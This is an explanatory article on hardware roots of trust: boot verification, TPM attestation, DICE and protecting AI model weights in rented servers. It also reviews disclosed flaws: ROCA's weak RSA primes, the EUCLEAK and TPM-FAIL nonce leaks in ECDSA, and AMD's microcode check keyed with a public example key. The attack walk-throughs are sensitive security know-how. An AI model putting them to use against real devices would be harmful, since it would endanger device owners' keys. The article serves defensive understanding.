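# Hardware roots of trust for AI and cryptographic systems, and the limits of off-the-shelf security components

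## What a hardware root of trust is and why AI and cryptographic systems need one

A hardware root of trust is the part of a computer that holds its first secret keys and runs its first code. In most designs it consists of some read-only memory, a bank of fuses and a little logic for computing hashes (short fingerprints of data) and checking digital signatures. Phones, laptops, bank cards and AI accelerators contain one. A server usually contains several, because its disk controllers, network cards and graphics processors each run their own startup code. Every security check on the machine depends on the root of trust, and none of them can verify the root of trust itself.

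NIST's *Roots of Trust* (2016), a reference page from the US standards agency, describes roots of trust as highly reliable components that perform specific, critical security functions. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft from the same agency, says that everyone has to trust such a component "because its misbehavior cannot be detected".

### Why something has to go unchecked

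An administrator wants to know whether a server is running the operating system she installed. She can run a program that hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system, and compares the result with a known value. But the kernel controls what that program reads from the disk, so a tampered kernel can return a clean copy of itself. She could instead check the kernel from the boot loader, which runs earlier. Then she would need to verify the boot loader, then the firmware under it, and then the microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor that carry out a program's instructions.

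"Reflections on Trusting Trust", a 1984 essay by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson that also circulates online as *Ken Thompson's "cc hack"*, describes a C compiler that plants a back door whenever it compiles the login program and copies its own alteration whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker can then delete the alteration from the compiler's source code, because the installed binary adds it to each new compiler. After that, reading the source code of both programs would reveal nothing. Thompson added that he could have used an assembler, a loader or microcode instead, and that such bugs are harder to detect at lower levels.

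So the checking has to stop at a part that somebody simply decides to trust. *RFC 9334*, the IETF's reference architecture for remote attestation, distinguishes trust, which is a choice someone makes about a system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system itself. A root of trust is trusted automatically, whether or not it is trustworthy. Engineers put the root of trust in hardware mostly because malware cannot rewrite hardware.

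### From power-on to attestation

When a chip powers on, its processor starts executing at a fixed address in the boot ROM, whose contents the factory builds into the silicon. The chip also has one-time-programmable fuses, each holding a single bit that the manufacturer can burn once and never restore. The fuses hold data that varies by chip or customer, such as a secret number unique to the device and the public key of whoever may sign its firmware. Some chips store a hash of the public key instead, to save fuses.

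Secure boot starts with the root of trust. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on finding bugs in roots of trust, describes the sequence. The ROM code verifies a signature over the next stage of firmware against the fixed public key, that stage verifies the one after it, and so on. If a signature fails, the device refuses to run the code. A valid signature proves only that someone with the private signing key signed the code, so a thief who steals the key can sign any code. An old release with a known vulnerability still has a valid signature, which is why designs also store a minimum version number and reject anything below it.

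Measured boot blocks nothing. Each stage hashes the next one before running it and puts the hash where later stages cannot erase it. On a PC or server that place is usually the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standardised security chip or firmware module with a set of special registers. Software can never write to these registers directly. It can only "extend" them:

`new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)`

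where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ joins two strings end to end. After three stages the register holds a hash of a hash of a hash, and the order matters. A malicious second stage gets to run only after the first stage has already folded the malicious code's hash into the register. To hide, it would have to find an input that brings the register back to the expected value, and a sound hash function makes that infeasible.

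Attestation turns this record into evidence for an outside verifier. The verifier sends a nonce, a large random number used once. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce, using a key that it will not use to sign forged reports from outside the module. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate behind the key, and the nonce, without which the machine could resend an old report. It then replays the measurement log to confirm that it produces the signed values, and compares each measurement with a list of known good ones. Somebody must then act on the result. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that standardises TPMs, points out that a verifier has no effect on security if it only logs results where nobody checks them.

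The scheme has two limits. First, the measurements cover only what the machine loaded at start-up, so an attacker who exploits a bug in the running kernel doesn't change the boot hashes. Linux can also measure files as it opens them, but not what happens to them in memory. Second, the first link in the chain is itself unchecked. A diagram in Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) includes the label "Nothing checks Layer Zero". Layer Zero is often bigger than people imagine, because many processors must load microcode and initialise a memory controller before they can hash anything, and all of that is part of the root. The group sets no standard for what belongs in Layer Zero because it depends so heavily on the processor.

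### DICE, and a boot with one stage altered

A TPM adds cost and takes up board space. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) provides attestation with much less hardware and needs only a secret, a hash function and a latch. It does this by making each boot stage's keys depend on the code of that stage and all earlier stages.

The secret is the Unique Device Secret (UDS), a random number that normally only the DICE code can read. Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE*, a detailed recipe from an open-source project for embedded software, requires at least 256 bits. After a reset, the ROM hashes the first stage of firmware and mixes the two. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives two acceptable formulas for the result, the Compound Device Identifier (CDI):

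`CDI = H(UDS ‖ H(firmware))` or `CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(firmware))`

HMAC is a keyed hash that uses the UDS as its key here, and it protects the UDS better than a plain hash does. With either one, nobody can recover the UDS from the CDI. The ROM then closes the latch, which makes the UDS unreadable until the next reset. It also wipes any leftovers from memory and passes the CDI to the firmware it just measured. That firmware uses the CDI as its own starting secret and repeats the procedure for the next stage, erasing the CDI before handing over control.

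Take a device that boots in three stages, with hashes h1, h2 and h3, and write F for the mixing function. Suppose an attacker has replaced the second stage, whose hash is now h2′. (Suppose also that secure boot was off or had a hole in it, since otherwise the device would have refused to run the replacement.)

| Stage | Secret in a clean boot | Secret after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | CDI1 = F(UDS, h1) | CDI1, unchanged |
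| 2 | CDI2 = F(CDI1, h2) | CDI2′ = F(CDI1, h2′) |
| 3 | CDI3 = F(CDI2, h3) | CDI3′ = F(CDI2′, h3) |

The third stage is byte for byte the same as before, and its secret has changed anyway.

Each secret also seeds a key pair, and each stage signs a certificate for the next one, containing that next stage's public key and hash. The chain starts from a certificate that the manufacturer issued in the factory for the key derived from the UDS. A remote verifier who asks the altered device for its certificates receives this:

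| Certificate for | Signing key | Hash inside | What the verifier can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The device | Manufacturer's | none | Genuine device |
| Stage 1 | Derived from UDS | h1 | Known good code |
| Stage 2 | Derived from CDI1 | h2′ | Unknown code |
| Stage 3 | Derived from CDI2′ | h3, or any other value | Nothing, since the altered stage 2 wrote it |

Every signature in the chain is valid, and h2′ reaches the verifier unaltered. The verifier catches the change only because h2′ is not on its list of good hashes.

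The attacker's code could try to forge a certificate for itself with the old hash h2, but that requires the key derived from CDI1, which stage 1 erased before handing over control. Since certificates are public, it could also send a genuine one saved from an earlier, clean boot. But that certificate contains a public key whose private half comes from CDI2, and the altered code has only CDI2′, so it can't continue the old chain or sign the verifier's fresh nonce with the old keys.

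The same property helps with repairs. If a buggy stage leaks its secret, patching the stage changes its hash, so that stage and every later one get new secrets, according to a Trusted Computing Group (2023) presentation.

If a device encrypted its disk under a key derived from CDI2, every legitimate update would lock the owner out. Pigweed's profile therefore derives a second, stable secret for encryption from the boot mode and the identity of the firmware's signing authority, but not from the code hash. An attacker who got altered code past a faulty signature check would also get this secret if the authority and mode were unchanged. Pigweed therefore warns that using the secret for encryption works well only alongside some form of secure boot.

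All of this depends on the ROM. DICE does not measure its own engine, so a device with a subverted engine can still produce a valid set of certificates. The Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine*, which describes Android's version, states that owners can patch and remotely verify the device's security "as long as the ROM isn't compromised".

### What cryptography asks of the hardware

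Cryptographers design ciphers on Kerckhoffs's principle, that an attacker may know everything except the key. In *Hardware Security*, a talk at a cryptography conference, Güneysu (2023) describes cryptographers as treating the secrecy of that key as somebody else's problem. Software has no good place to keep the key, because if it is stored in a program file, something else must protect the file. "White-box" cryptography tries to hide the key in the program's own code, but Güneysu considers it fully broken. Hardware can store the key in fuses or protected memory, or use circuits that derive a number from tiny manufacturing differences between chips.

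Güneysu describes an experiment in which researchers used a low-cost setup of commercially available parts to read a complete 256-bit encryption key from a programmable chip's battery-backed memory. They scanned a laser across the chip and measured its current draw. He concludes that an attacker with enough time and money can extract secrets from any conventional chip that lacks countermeasures.

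Keys also have to be unpredictable. A program that only follows instructions cannot generate unpredictable values, so the randomness has to come from a physical source such as electrical noise. If that randomness fails, even a mathematically sound scheme can be broken. In ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, each signature uses a new secret number, and anyone who learns one of these numbers can calculate the private key from the matching signature.

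The last requirement is that computing with a key should not reveal it. A side channel is information that leaks through timing, power use, radiation or memory traffic instead of through a program's output. For example, a chip draws slightly different current depending on the bits it switches. An attacker can record the power use over many encryptions, guess one small piece of the key, test whether the guess predicts the variations, and then move on to the next piece. Memory caches also leak information. A spying program fills part of the cache with its own data, lets the victim run, and then times its own reads. A slow read means the victim used that part of the cache. One hardware defence is masking, in which the chip draws a random bit r and stores a secret bit k as two shares, r and k ⊕ r (⊕ is exclusive-or), so that either share alone looks random. Designers prove such circuits secure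 against an adversary who learns the exact values of up to d wires. Güneysu warns that the proofs cover circuits only down to about the level of logic gates and that nobody has an adequate model of the physics below, so someone still has to test the finished chip.

Fault injection physically disrupts a processor's computation. A brief dip in the supply voltage or a laser pulse can make the processor skip an instruction or flip a bit. If it skips the branch that rejects a bad signature, the bad firmware runs, even if the code has no bugs. MacDonald and colleagues describe defenses against this in the firmware of OpenTitan, an open root-of-trust chip. The firmware checks a value again immediately after a branch has matched it, and stores true and false as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0. Those two numbers differ in eight bits, so one flipped bit cannot turn either into the other.

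A chip's threat model states which attackers and attacks it is designed to withstand, including, for example, whether it should survive a laser. Güneysu sorts attackers into three grades. A black-box attacker sees inputs, outputs and timing. A grey-box attacker also measures side channels and injects faults, and a white-box attacker opens the chip to probe and modify its circuits. Each successive grade of attack costs more to carry out and to defend against. A vendor can fairly say that an attack lies outside the threat model, but the customer's keys are still compromised. Güneysu remarks that real attackers do not care about adversary models, and neither does the public once someone publishes a break.

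### What AI workloads add

A company that has trained an expensive model often runs it on rented servers, where someone else controls the building, the host operating system and the firmware. The model's weights, the numbers produced by training, are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it has the model. Users' prompts are also at risk because they pass through the same memory as the weights. Tampering is a further concern, since altered weights can change how the model behaves and altered firmware can expose whatever the chip processes. Rajwade (2026), a Google Cloud architect, adds in the opinion piece *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* that auditors and regulators both need proof that the model answering is the one they examined and not a poisoned substitute.

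In this setting, the machine's operator must be treated as a potential attacker. The usual response is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor meant to prevent even the operator from reading or altering the code and data inside it. Confidential computing means running whole workloads in such regions and proving it by attestation. A model owner can ship the weights encrypted and have a server release the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. Most AI work happens on accelerators, so they need protection too. The Trusted Computing Group describes newer accelerators that support encrypted links ending inside the protected virtual machine, so the host operating system cannot read the data sent over them. It also concedes that a malicious host may still learn some information through side channels.

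Proving which model ran is harder than it sounds. Rajwade writes that the hardware's attestation report includes a hash of the model weights. That skips a step. Boot measurements cover firmware and the software that starts from it, and weights are an ordinary file that this software loads later. A hash of the weights gets into the evidence only if some already measured program computes it and puts it there, so the verifier has to trust that program as well. (Rajwade also has the TPM refusing to validate a tampered boot. A TPM records and signs, and the refusing is up to secure boot or the verifier.)

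A customer may learn very little from a software hash, even a correct one. The Trusted Computing Group points out that a hash becomes meaningful only once it is connected to something like an audit or published code, and that it gives no protection if a state compels the cloud provider to deploy a compromised build. The group also says that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly condemned.

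### Chips, blocks, modules and enclaves

The names for security hardware overlap because some describe where a component sits and others describe what it does. A root of trust can be a discrete chip on the circuit board or a block inside a larger chip (a system-on-chip). "Trusted Platform Module" (TPM) refers to a standard set of commands, and manufacturers deliver it in both forms. A discrete TPM can use manufacturing steps that hinder physical probing, but it communicates with the processor over wires that an attacker can tap. An integrated TPM exposes fewer wires but relies on the processor to isolate its secrets from everything else running there. Virtual TPMs are software for virtual machines, and the Trusted Computing Group does not assume that they have a hardware root of trust.

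A secure element is a small chip, shielded against physical attack, that stores keys and uses them without releasing them. Bank cards and login tokens contain them. A TEE instead protects large, general computations, and it needs a root of trust elsewhere in the hardware to attest to it. Some integrated TPMs run inside a TEE. One server may well combine a TPM for its operating system with DICE in its disk and network controllers.

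### Flaws that stay in the silicon

Engineers write a chip's digital logic as register-transfer-level code (RTL), which reads like a program. Software tools convert the RTL into gates and then into a layout, which a factory makes into silicon, including the boot ROM. After that, correcting the source code fixes only chips that have not yet been made. As MacDonald and colleagues put it, flaws in the ROM or the RTL persist in every deployed device. Firmware can sometimes avoid using a broken circuit, but a broken signature check in the ROM is harder to work around because the ROM runs before any firmware that could contain the workaround. Ageing algorithms cause the same problem as bugs. If a ROM can check only elliptic-curve signatures, no update will make it check the newer kinds designed to withstand quantum computers.

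Manufacturers can instead make the root updatable, under cryptographic protection. The customer then has to trust the update process, because whoever controls it also controls the root. In DICE, the customer may not notice a change, because updating the engine does not normally alter the CDI.

Anyone building a server, a login token or an AI chip therefore picks a root of trust knowing that some mistakes in it will last as long as the product. The common choice is an off-the-shelf component, which is usually closed to inspection. Companies that don't design silicon have few alternatives, and they depend on the vendor's skill and on whatever certificates it holds. They can also look for an open design, such as OpenTitan, which ships in Chromebooks, or Caliptra, which provides a root of trust for data-centre chips. Outsiders can read the source of both, but Thompson's problem still applies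 to the hardware, since reading the RTL does not establish that the factory built that RTL. A company with enough money and time can instead build a new root to fit its own threat model, but it then has to find the mistakes itself.

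## Certified Infineon security chips with flawed cryptography

Infineon Technologies, a German company, is one of the three largest makers of security chips. Its chips go into laptops, passports, national identity cards and login tokens. Infineon also offers a cryptographic library that runs on the chip, so customers do not have to write their own RSA or elliptic-curve code. Both the chips and the library hold certificates under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products.

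Researchers have twice found serious flaws in Infineon's cryptographic library. ROCA (2017) let outsiders calculate a private RSA key from the public one. EUCLEAK (2024) let someone with a few minutes' physical access to a chip copy its signing key. Both flaws were in the library's code, not the silicon, so customers who bought the chip without the library and wrote their own code were not affected.

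### ROCA: primes with a pattern

An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two large secret primes, p and q. Anyone who can factor N into p and q has the private key. The usual way to find a prime is to test random numbers until one passes, which is slow on a smartcard's small processor. Infineon used a shortcut, which its *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* calls "Fast Prime".

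Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out the shortcut without seeing any of its code. They generated keys on Infineon cards, exported them, and noticed that the primes left uneven remainders when divided by small numbers. Every prime turned out to have the form

`p = t·M + (65537^a mod M)`

where M is a fixed number, the product of the first few dozen primes or more (2·3·5·7 and so on), and only t and a vary. In a 512-bit key each prime is 256 bits long, but M accounts for 219 of those bits. That leaves 37 bits for t and 62 for a, so the library was choosing from about 2^99 primes instead of 2^256.

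A small example shows why outsiders can recognise such a key. If M is 2·3·5·7 = 210, an ordinary large prime can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by M, but the powers of 65537 leave only 12, starting with 17, 79 and 83. The primes p = 227 (210 + 17) and q = 499 (2·210 + 79) leave two of these remainders. Their product, N = 113,273, leaves 83, which is also one of the 12 because multiplying two powers of 65537 gives another power of 65537. Anyone can therefore check N for this pattern without knowing p or q.

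With M = 210, one ordinary key in four would pass this test by accident. With the M actually used for 512-bit keys, the chance is about 2^-154, and it is smaller for longer keys. The test takes microseconds. Nemec and colleagues ran it on three million keys from the library and a million from OpenSSL, a common software library. It detected every key from the first group and gave no false positives on the second.

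Factoring takes more work. Don Coppersmith showed in 1996 that someone who knows half the bits of p can calculate the rest. An attacker who guesses a correctly knows the remainder of p modulo M, but for a 2048-bit key there are about 2^255 guesses to try. For keys of this size M has 971 bits and Coppersmith's method needs just over 512, so the researchers could discard some of the factors of M. The prime still has the same form for the smaller number M′, and 65537 has far fewer distinct powers modulo M′. (In the small version, dropping the 7 leaves 30, and the 12 possible remainders become 4.) The best M′ left about 2^34 guesses, each taking a fifth of a second.

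The table gives their worst-case estimates. The average is half as much.

| Key length | Guesses | Time on one processor core | Cost on rented Amazon servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 bits | 2^19 | 1.93 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 bits | 2^29 | 97 days | $76 |
| 2048 bits | 2^34 | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3072 bits | 2^99 | 2.84 × 10^25 years | $8 × 10^27 |
| 4096 bits | 2^55 | 1.28 × 10^9 years | $366 billion |

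The guesses are independent, so a thousand cores would factor a 2048-bit key in under two months. A 4096-bit key is easier to factor than a 3072-bit key because the library used a larger M for it, and the attacker can discard more of that M. For 3072-bit keys the library used the same M as for 2048-bit keys, which leaves little to discard.

The team factored randomly chosen 512-bit and 1024-bit keys. For 2048-bit keys, they generated 137,000 on an affected card and broke the 24 that needed the fewest guesses, each within a week. The 2048-bit figure is therefore an extrapolation, but Infineon did not dispute its scale and put the average at about 50 years on one computer.

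Infineon's shortcut for generating RSA keys was unusually weak, though the company's *Information on software update of RSA key generation function* presents the problem as new mathematics applied to shortcuts that are "common practice today". Nemec and colleagues note that their attack does not work on a similar published method, which picks a random base each time, whereas Infineon always used 65537. They also found no pattern like Infineon's in cards from five other manufacturers.

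### Laptops and Estonian identity cards

In a sample of 41 laptop models with TPMs, ten produced vulnerable keys. Owners of the older TPM 1.2 could not switch to a longer key, because that version supports RSA only at 2048 bits. Someone who factors a TPM's endorsement key, the permanent key that identifies it as genuine, can present a key made elsewhere as one that the TPM protects. A remote verifier would then accept a forged boot report. Factoring the TPM's storage key exposes everything the chip has encrypted to store outside itself. Nemec and colleagues concluded that a thief could decrypt a stolen laptop's disk this way if Microsoft's BitLocker protected it with a TPM and a PIN, though they did not carry out that attack.

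Estonia's identity cards let citizens sign documents and use government services online, and the country runs a public directory of the cards' keys. The researchers sampled about a tenth of the citizens listed and found that 55% of the keys were vulnerable. All 4,414 keys in their sample of e-residents (foreigners who hold an Estonian digital identity) were also vulnerable.

According to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), the flaw affected around 800,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people. The police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards on 3 November 2017. By then, engineers had prepared a software update that cardholders could install on their own computers, so the state did not have to replace the cards. By the end of March 2018, people had renewed 494,000 cards, or 95% of those in electronic use, and the government revoked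 the certificates of almost 300,000 others. The Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) adds that officials knew of no case of anyone abusing the flaw.

Laptop owners needed new TPM firmware and then new keys, because a patch does not fix existing weak keys. *Public disclosure*, a page from the researchers' laboratory, CRoCS, lists Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu among the companies that issued updates. Fujitsu warns in *Infineon TPM Vulnerability* that older, unsupported machines will not get an update. Many smartcards keep the library in read-only memory, so it cannot be corrected, but their owners could still generate a key elsewhere and load it onto the card.

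### EUCLEAK: a signature that exposes its own secret number

To sign a message whose hash is h with ECDSA, the chip draws its one-time secret number k, computes a number r from k using the elliptic curve, and then computes

`s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n`

Here d is the private key, n is a fixed public number, and k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k modulo n. The signature is the pair (r, s). A verifier knows everything in the equation except k and d. If k leaks, only d is left, and school algebra finds it. Multiply both sides by k to get sk = h + rd, subtract h and divide by r:

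`d = (sk − h)r⁻¹ mod n`

If n = 23, d = 7, k = 5, h = 12 and r = 9, the inverse of k modulo n is 14, because 5·14 = 70 = 3·23 + 1. So s = 14·(12 + 63) mod 23 = 15. An attacker who knows k computes 15·5 − 12 = 63, which is 17 modulo 23. Multiplying 17 by 18, the inverse of 9, gives 306, which is 7 modulo 23, the private key d.

Infineon's library leaked k while computing k⁻¹. It used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which divides n by k, then k by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is 1. With n = 23 and k = 5, there are three divisions, with quotients 4, 1 and 1. With k = 7, there are two, and both quotients are 3. Someone who learns the quotients can run the steps backwards to obtain k. The time Infineon's code spent on each division depended on the numbers being divided, so a recording of the chip's activity contained information about the quotients.

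As a defence, the library multiplied k by a random 32-bit number before inverting it, so an observer would recover only the product. But that number has only about four billion possible values, and the attacker can use r to confirm the right one, so a standard search finds it in seconds.

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes how Roche found all this from the outside. Roche, who works at the French security company NinjaLab, targeted the YubiKey 5, a small USB device that proves its owner's identity to websites by signing a challenge. A YubiKey never reveals its private keys, so he practised on a Feitian smartcard that had a similar Infineon chip and let him load his own keys. The card could also verify signatures, which includes the same kind of inversion on public numbers. Infineon had left out the masking there because nothing was secret, so he could match known numbers to the electromagnetic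 signal. The project took two years, with long breaks.

Roche opened a YubiKey 5Ci, put a small electromagnetic probe over the chip and recorded 200 signatures. He selected six of them and recovered the private key from five. The recording takes a few minutes. He estimates that opening, measuring and closing the token would take less than an hour, although he did not work out how to close it without leaving traces. The analysis took him about 24 hours, mostly sorting signals by hand, and he expects automation to cut this to under an hour. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. For the YubiKey he used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but he believes the cheaper one in the basic setup would have been good enough.

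A thief would also need the victim's password for sites that ask for one, and would have to repeat the recording for every account because the token keeps a separate key for each. EUCLEAK is therefore mostly a threat to people whom an attacker has singled out. Roche says that a vulnerable token is still safer than none, since its main purpose is to stop phishing. Aaron Kondziela of the security consultancy NCC Group describes a later reproduction of the attack in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (2025).

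### Which products, and what has changed

Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rates the flaw moderate, at 4.9 out of 10, and lists the affected products: the YubiKey 5 and Security Key series with firmware before 5.7, the YubiKey Bio before 5.7.2, and the YubiHSM 2 key-storage module for servers before 2.4.0. The advisory also notes that someone who extracts a token's attestation key can build a fake that passes as a genuine YubiKey. Another manufacturer, Swissbit, had to fix its iShield Key 1, according to its *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024).

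The evidence for Infineon's other chips was less direct at first. Roche confirmed the same timing leak on the Optiga Trust M, a newer security chip, but did not extract a key. On an Infineon TPM, he saw only a signal of the right shape. He suspected that every Infineon chip running the library was vulnerable, which Infineon would neither confirm nor deny. Infineon wrote a patch that makes the random multiplier as long as k. It offered Roche a corrected TPM to test, but he declined because he could hardly have verified the change without the source code. Heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which certifies most of these chips, later issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with the fix. The BSI also said that the German identity card was not vulnerable.

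### The same kind of mistake at Intel and STMicroelectronics

Other companies' TPMs also leaked information about k. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) timed signatures on several TPMs and found a leak in Intel's firmware TPM and in a separate chip from STMicroelectronics. Both signed faster when k began with more zero bits. An attacker who keeps the fastest signatures learns only a few bits of each k, but this is enough to recover d. If k starts with eight zero bits, for example, only about one in 256 candidates for d is consistent with that signature. A few dozen such signatures leave a single candidate, which lattice reduction can find without trying every possible d.

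The researchers recovered the Intel TPM's key from about 1,300 signatures in under two minutes, and the STMicroelectronics chip's key from fewer than 40,000 signatures. Unlike EUCLEAK, this attack did not always require physical access. The researchers recovered the key of a VPN server with an Intel TPM by timing 45,000 login attempts over a local network. Intel said that the TPM contained an outdated version of Intel's own cryptographic library, and released a patch in November 2019. STMicroelectronics gave the researchers a corrected chip, which withstood their attack, and the company's *Information on ECDSA signature generation* states that the updates passed a new evaluation.

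### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

The vendor describes what the product protects and against which attacks, often following a standard template for that type. An accredited private laboratory examines the product and tries to break it. A government body, such as the BSI, then issues the certificate, which applies to exact versions of the hardware and software. The grade includes a vulnerability score from 1 to 5. Infineon's security chips with the library had the top score, and its TPMs had a 4.

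Roche counted about 80 certifications of chips containing the vulnerable code between 2010 and 2024. One laboratory, TÜVIT, carried out all of them, so the code got far fewer than 80 independent examinations. Evaluations of products built on the chips don't add many more, because a company that puts, for example, a passport application on a certified chip can rely on the chip's certificate and have only its own part evaluated.

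The evaluators have a partial excuse for missing EUCLEAK, because Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on this version of Euclid's algorithm and other researchers had described it as safe. But a running time that depends on a secret is a classic warning sign, and Roche found it surprising as soon as he saw it. The evaluators had even less excuse for missing TPM-FAIL, because the template for TPMs explicitly required protection against timing attacks, and the STMicroelectronics chip was certified under it anyway. ROCA differed in that each key worked correctly, with two real primes and valid signatures, and the weakness appeared only in statistics over many keys.

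It isn't clear how much the laboratories could see. Nemec and colleagues write that Infineon supplied the RSA library only as compiled code, even for certification, while Roche writes that laboratories do have access to source code. Nemec's team also objects to the scoring, which gives a product extra points if attackers would have trouble obtaining its design. They argue that this rewards secrecy, and that secrecy delayed the discovery of ROCA while the number of affected devices grew to at least tens of millions. (Some makers of cryptocurrency wallets have similar complaints about closed secure elements.)

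Buyers have to check what a chip's certificate covers, not only that the chip is certified. On 3 July 2024, while EUCLEAK was still confidential, the BSI issued one group of Infineon chips a certificate that no longer covered any cryptographic library. STMicroelectronics (2024) tells its customers that no level of certification guarantees resistance to every attack.

### The argument for buying anyway

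The buyers would not necessarily have done better on their own. Ben Levine, then a senior director of security product marketing at the chip-design company Rambus, argues that secure hardware is harder to develop than it looks and that "learning from lots of mistakes takes a lot of time". He recommends an off-the-shelf root of trust from a vendor with a good record. Rambus sells such products, so his advice serves his employer, but it is still reasonable. Specialists made the mistakes described here, and newcomers would probably make cruder ones. Even a large chipmaker can make mistakes in-house, as AMD did with its signature check on processor microcode.

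Chip vendors have a mixed record of learning from mistakes. When EUCLEAK came out, STMicroelectronics could say that its certified products use a different algorithm that inverts k in constant time. Infineon received the ROCA team's report in February 2017, but the faulty inversion behind EUCLEAK stayed in its library for another seven years and went into newer chips.

Systems that share a component also share its failures. Schneier on Security's *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw* (2017) quotes Estonian recommendations to depend less on a single identity platform and to plan for replacing cryptographic algorithms. Nemec and colleagues suggest generating each key with two or more independent implementations so that one flawed library cannot compromise the key, but this would require changing existing protocols.

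Yubico chose to replace Infineon's library with its own. Roche checked new YubiKeys and found that the EUCLEAK leak was gone.

Vendors also disagree about whether to allow firmware updates. Levine wants a root of trust that its maker can update securely. Infineon now advertises a TPM whose firmware updates are protected against quantum computers. AAP's *Infineon advances Physical AI security against quantum-era threats with certified TPM solution*, a company press release from June 2026, offers it to builders of robots on NVIDIA's Jetson Thor platform as a place to keep the keys to their AI models. Yubico does not allow firmware updates on its tokens, arguing that updates can introduce new vulnerabilities. It also has no replacement programme for EUCLEAK, so a YubiKey sold with the old library will always have the flaw.

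## AMD's faulty check on processor microcode

AMD designs its own processors, including the check that determines which microcode they accept. In September 2024, five security researchers at Google told the company that this check was broken. The flaw, called EntrySign, affects AMD's Zen processors from the first generation, released in 2017, to Zen 5. Its effect on confidential computing is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2024-56161.

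### What microcode controls

For complicated instructions, a processor runs short built-in programs, called microcode, from ROM on the chip. These programs have bugs, and AMD has let its customers install corrections since the K8 processors of 2003, according to CCC's *The Angry Path to Zen*, a talk on AMD microcode. A correction overrides part of the ROM without changing it and is lost when the machine restarts, so the BIOS or the operating system has to load it again at every start.

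Whoever writes a processor's microcode decides what its instructions do. An operating system's kernel runs at a privilege level called ring 0. Thinkst's *EntrySign*, an abstract of a talk by the researchers, places microcode beyond ring 0, with "maximum control over the x86 core and the internal buffers within". AMD's processors therefore accept only microcode updates that AMD has signed.

SEV-SNP, AMD's trusted execution environment for whole virtual machines, encrypts a guest's memory so that the host cannot read it. But the processor has to decrypt data before it can compute with it, and the instructions that do the computing run on microcode. A malicious microcode patch could compromise a guest without breaking the encryption. For example, it could make RDRAND, the instruction that supplies random numbers, return numbers the attacker already knows, and the guest would then generate predictable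 keys. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) therefore lists AMD's microcode among the things that a SEV-SNP user has to trust.

### A message authentication code where a hash belonged

According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025), every microcode patch comes with a 2048-bit RSA public key and a signature. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the public key and compares it with a 128-bit value that AMD put into the chip at manufacture. If they match, the processor treats the key as AMD's and uses it to verify the signature. This is safe only if nobody can make a different key with the same fingerprint.

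A cryptographic hash function has no secret key, so anyone can compute it, and it counts as secure only if nobody can find two inputs with the same output.

A message authentication code (MAC) lets two parties who share a secret key confirm that a message came from someone with the key. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message, and the receiver recomputes the tag to check that it matches. To be secure, a MAC only has to stop people without the key from producing valid tags, since anyone with the key can produce them anyway.

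AMD computed its fingerprints with AES-CMAC, a standard MAC that uses the AES cipher. CMAC cuts a message into 128-bit blocks m1, m2, m3 and so on, and encrypts them in a chain:

`c1 = E(m1), c2 = E(c1 ⊕ m2), c3 = E(c2 ⊕ m3), …`

E is AES encryption under the secret key, and the last c is the tag. (The real function also mixes a number derived from the key into the last block, which makes no difference here.) Without the key, nobody can calculate the intermediate values, and changing one block alters everything after it unpredictably. Someone with the key can calculate them all. If he replaces m1 with another block, so that c1 becomes c1′, he can cancel the change in the next block:

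`m2′ = m2 ⊕ c1 ⊕ c1′`

Then c1′ ⊕ m2′ equals c1 ⊕ m2, and the rest of the chain comes out as before.

In a toy version, the blocks are numbers from 0 to 15, and E(x) = 7x + 3 mod 16 replaces AES. The message (5, 9) gives c1 = E(5) = 6. Then 6 ⊕ 9 = 15, and the tag is E(15) = 12. An attacker who wants the message to start with 2 calculates c1′ = E(2) = 1 and picks 9 ⊕ 6 ⊕ 1 = 14 as the second block. Since 1 ⊕ 14 is also 15, the message (2, 14) has the same tag, 12.

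A 2048-bit public key fills sixteen real blocks. The attacker can choose most of them freely and calculate one to make the fingerprint match, which leaves plenty of room to look for a key whose private half he can work out. (Strictly, he has to match one given fingerprint, which is harder than finding any two inputs that agree. With a known key, CMAC prevents neither.)

He still has to get the AES key. Every Zen processor has to compute the same fingerprint for AMD's public key, so they all need the same AES key, and extracting it from one chip compromises the rest. In *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, a series of posts to a security mailing list, Solar Designer (2025) quotes the Google researchers' write-up. The researchers mention reading the key out of the ROM with a scanning electron microscope or deducing it from the chip's power use, and consider it safe to assume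 that such a key "will not remain secret forever".

The key had never been secret. The researchers noticed that the key in an old Zen 1 processor was the example key printed in NIST's publication on CMAC, and AMD kept using it until at least Zen 4.

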